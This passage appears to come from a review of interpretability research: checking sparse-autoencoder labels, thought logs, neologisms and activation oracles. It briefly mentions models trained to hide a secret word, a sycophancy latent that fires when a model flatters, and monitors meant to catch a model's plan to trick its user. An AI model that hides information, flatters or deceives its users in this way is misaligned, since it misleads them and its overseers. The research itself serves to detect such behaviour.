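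Steering confirmed this for the "coff" latent. When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Since the model still produced a word with the right meaning, it must have represented the difference between coffins and coffee somewhere other than in this latent.

Other labels were too coarse. Latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 had the same label, "references to coffee", but fired on different parts of the same passage and changed the model's output in different ways. Layer 18 alone had five latents with labels about coffee. For each of these, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for the latent about cafés. If the labels distinguished the latents, each set of terms should have activated its own latent most strongly, but only two of the five sets did.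 The terms for coffee's "cultural significance" scored 1.09 on their own latent and 4.16 on the one for "mentions of coffee".

The researchers picked their examples by hand and used short phrases, so the study doesn't show how common bad labels are. It does show that we can't assume two latents with the same label are the same feature, and that different labels are weak evidence that the features differ.

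### Good labels for untrained networks

A label can also accurately predict a latent's activity without revealing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model write a label for each sampled latent. They then scored the labels by fuzzing, which means marking tokens in a text, giving a language model the label, and asking it which markings match the latent's real activity.

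In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels scored well because even a network with random weights usually gives the same token a similar activation each time. An SAE can then learn a latent for "the", and "the word 'the'" is an accurate label for it, but the label describes a regularity in the text rather than something the network computed.

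Heap and colleagues found that the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens better separated the trained models from the random ones. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if latents there were more abstract, but stayed low in the random models. Heap and colleagues claim that average label scores are poor evidence that SAEs find something more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

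### Checking a label in both directions

A latent's label has to predict when the latent fires, and the firing has to predict that the label applies, but one can hold without the other. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 passages are about coffee, and that a latent labelled "coffee" fires on 90 of them and on 1 per cent of the rest. The label looks excellent on a test with equal numbers of passages about coffee and about other subjects. But in the full collection the latent also fires on 999 passages about other subjects, so only about 8 per cent of the passages it fires on fit the label.

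Researchers can check a label as follows:

1. *From the label to the latent.* Write new inputs that fit the label, including paraphrases, other languages and unusual contexts, and record how many activate the latent.
2. *From the latent to the label.* Sample inputs from the latent's whole range of activity, and record how many fit the label. The strongest examples alone give too favourable a picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on random fragments of text.
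3. *Look for a label that is too fine.* Test near misses, such as "coffin" for coffee or photography for exposure. If the latent responds to them in the same way, broaden the label.
4. *Look for a label that is too coarse.* Compare inputs that fit the label equally well. If the latent, or the network's later processing, treats them differently in a systematic way, narrow the label or split it.
5. *Intervene.* Strengthen and suppress the latent, and check that the output changes as the label predicts, including on the near misses.
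6. *Run controls.* Score the same labels after shuffling them among the latents, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) did, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights.

A revised label needs to be tested on new inputs. A distinction that doesn't affect the latent may still be present elsewhere in the network, as with "coffin".

### Logging a network's thoughts

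Even a perfect list of labels would leave out how the concepts fit together. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that an earthquake has happened is different from having an earthquake as a goal.

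Chalmers proposes *propositional interpretability*, which explains a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The long-term aim is a *thought log* that records the most important of these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning and an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will achieve it. He avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using terms like "belief" and "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat.

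Existing methods supply parts of such a log. An SAE could record which concepts are active, though not every latent is a concept. A latent for sycophancy, for example, may fire when a model flatters someone, even if the model has no concept of flattery. Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt combined a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe for which name is bound to which country. Together these produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only in small, artificial settings where researchers know the possible propositions in advance, and it doesn't distinguish beliefs from goals.

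*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises an objection that goes back to Quine's "gavagai". Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain a system's behaviour equally well. If so, there is no unique log, and the log's contents depend partly on the interpreter. The abstract concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or give up the view that attitudes are whatever best rationalises a system's behaviour and internal organisation.

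Chalmers can partly reply, because he allows interpreters to use everything about a network's internal processing and would judge a state's content by both the information it carries and how the system uses it. These constraints rule out many interpretations, but not all. In chess, "I win" and "my opponent loses" are true in exactly the same games, so researchers could not tell from any game which is the program's goal. "I win" and "I don't lose" differ when a game ends in a draw, so researchers could test which goal fits by giving the program a choice between a safe draw and a risky attempt to win.

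The objection therefore limits how fine-grained a thought log can be, but it doesn't make the log useless. A log that recorded "win, or equivalently make the opponent lose" could still alert its readers to a goal that matters. Indeterminacy also doesn't prevent a log from distinguishing between killing humans and not killing them, because that difference obviously affects what a system does.

### New words for machine concepts

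Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should invent words for network concepts that no existing phrase fits. Calling a neuron a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds them that the two probably differ. Useful words also tend to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative.

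One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector for that word. In one experiment, researchers trained a word to mean "diverse" and asked a Gemma model to guess a number between 1 and 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. The ordinary model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and found the right number only about 20 per cent of the time even with 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses were much more varied.

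The researchers trained another word, meant to capture Gemma's standard for a good answer, on pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe in this sense, the model wrote effusively, but when asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they argue that we would struggle to talk about houses if we had to define "house" every time. A short word is also easier to combine with others.

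Finding out what the new word means is harder. Training gives it whatever meaning best separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so if the preferred answers are both better and more effusive, the word may pick up either property. Asking the model can help, but its answers can be surprising. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked for synonyms, the model's list included "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) notes that asking for "a lack answer" did make the responses much shorter, so the synonym was accurate for the model even though it would mislead an English speaker. A new word therefore avoids a false label without supplying a true one, and needs the same checks as any other label.

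### Descriptions written by models

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts activations from one model into the prompt of another, which then answers questions about them. In one test, the second model had to recover a secret word that the first had been trained to hide. Prose descriptions can express negation, relationships and degrees of confidence, which a list of labels can't.

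*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder, in which one model turns an activation into text and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the two activations, which penalises descriptions that are too coarse. If two equally common activations lie at −1 and +1 along some direction and receive the same description, the second model's best output is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 each time.

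The check is much worse at catching descriptions that are false or too fine. Suppose the first model writes "a German violinist" for every activation about violinists. The second can learn to ignore "German" and reconstruct the activations just as well. In practice, the explanations do contain false claims about the model's input, and further training doesn't make these less frequent. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text distinguishes the activations, but not that it does so in the way an English reader would expect.

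Descriptions can also omit concepts that are present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such cases. Oracles also make the opposite error, often answering when they have little basis for it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) recommends judging confidence by how often an answer recurs over several samples. Another useful check is to ask about a concept that the task requires. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with sentences that a model can complete only by working out an unstated intermediate idea, so researchers know in advance what a good description should mention.

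Methods that read activations as sets of words still capture relationships poorly. The J-lens (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) assigns each word in a model's vocabulary the direction that tends to make the model produce it. It describes an activation by the few words whose directions best account for it. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the part of the activation accounted for by those directions records who did what to whom. In three models, probes on the full activation identified the roles almost perfectly. Probes restricted to the J-lens part did worse than probes on a random subspace of the same size.

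This matters for safety because, as Dawlah and colleagues point out, a model's plan to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to trick the model. Both plans could produce the same list of words, although the network represents the difference. A monitor for deception would need to detect the bindings as well as the concepts, for instance with a probe trained on pairs of sentences that use the same words in opposite roles.
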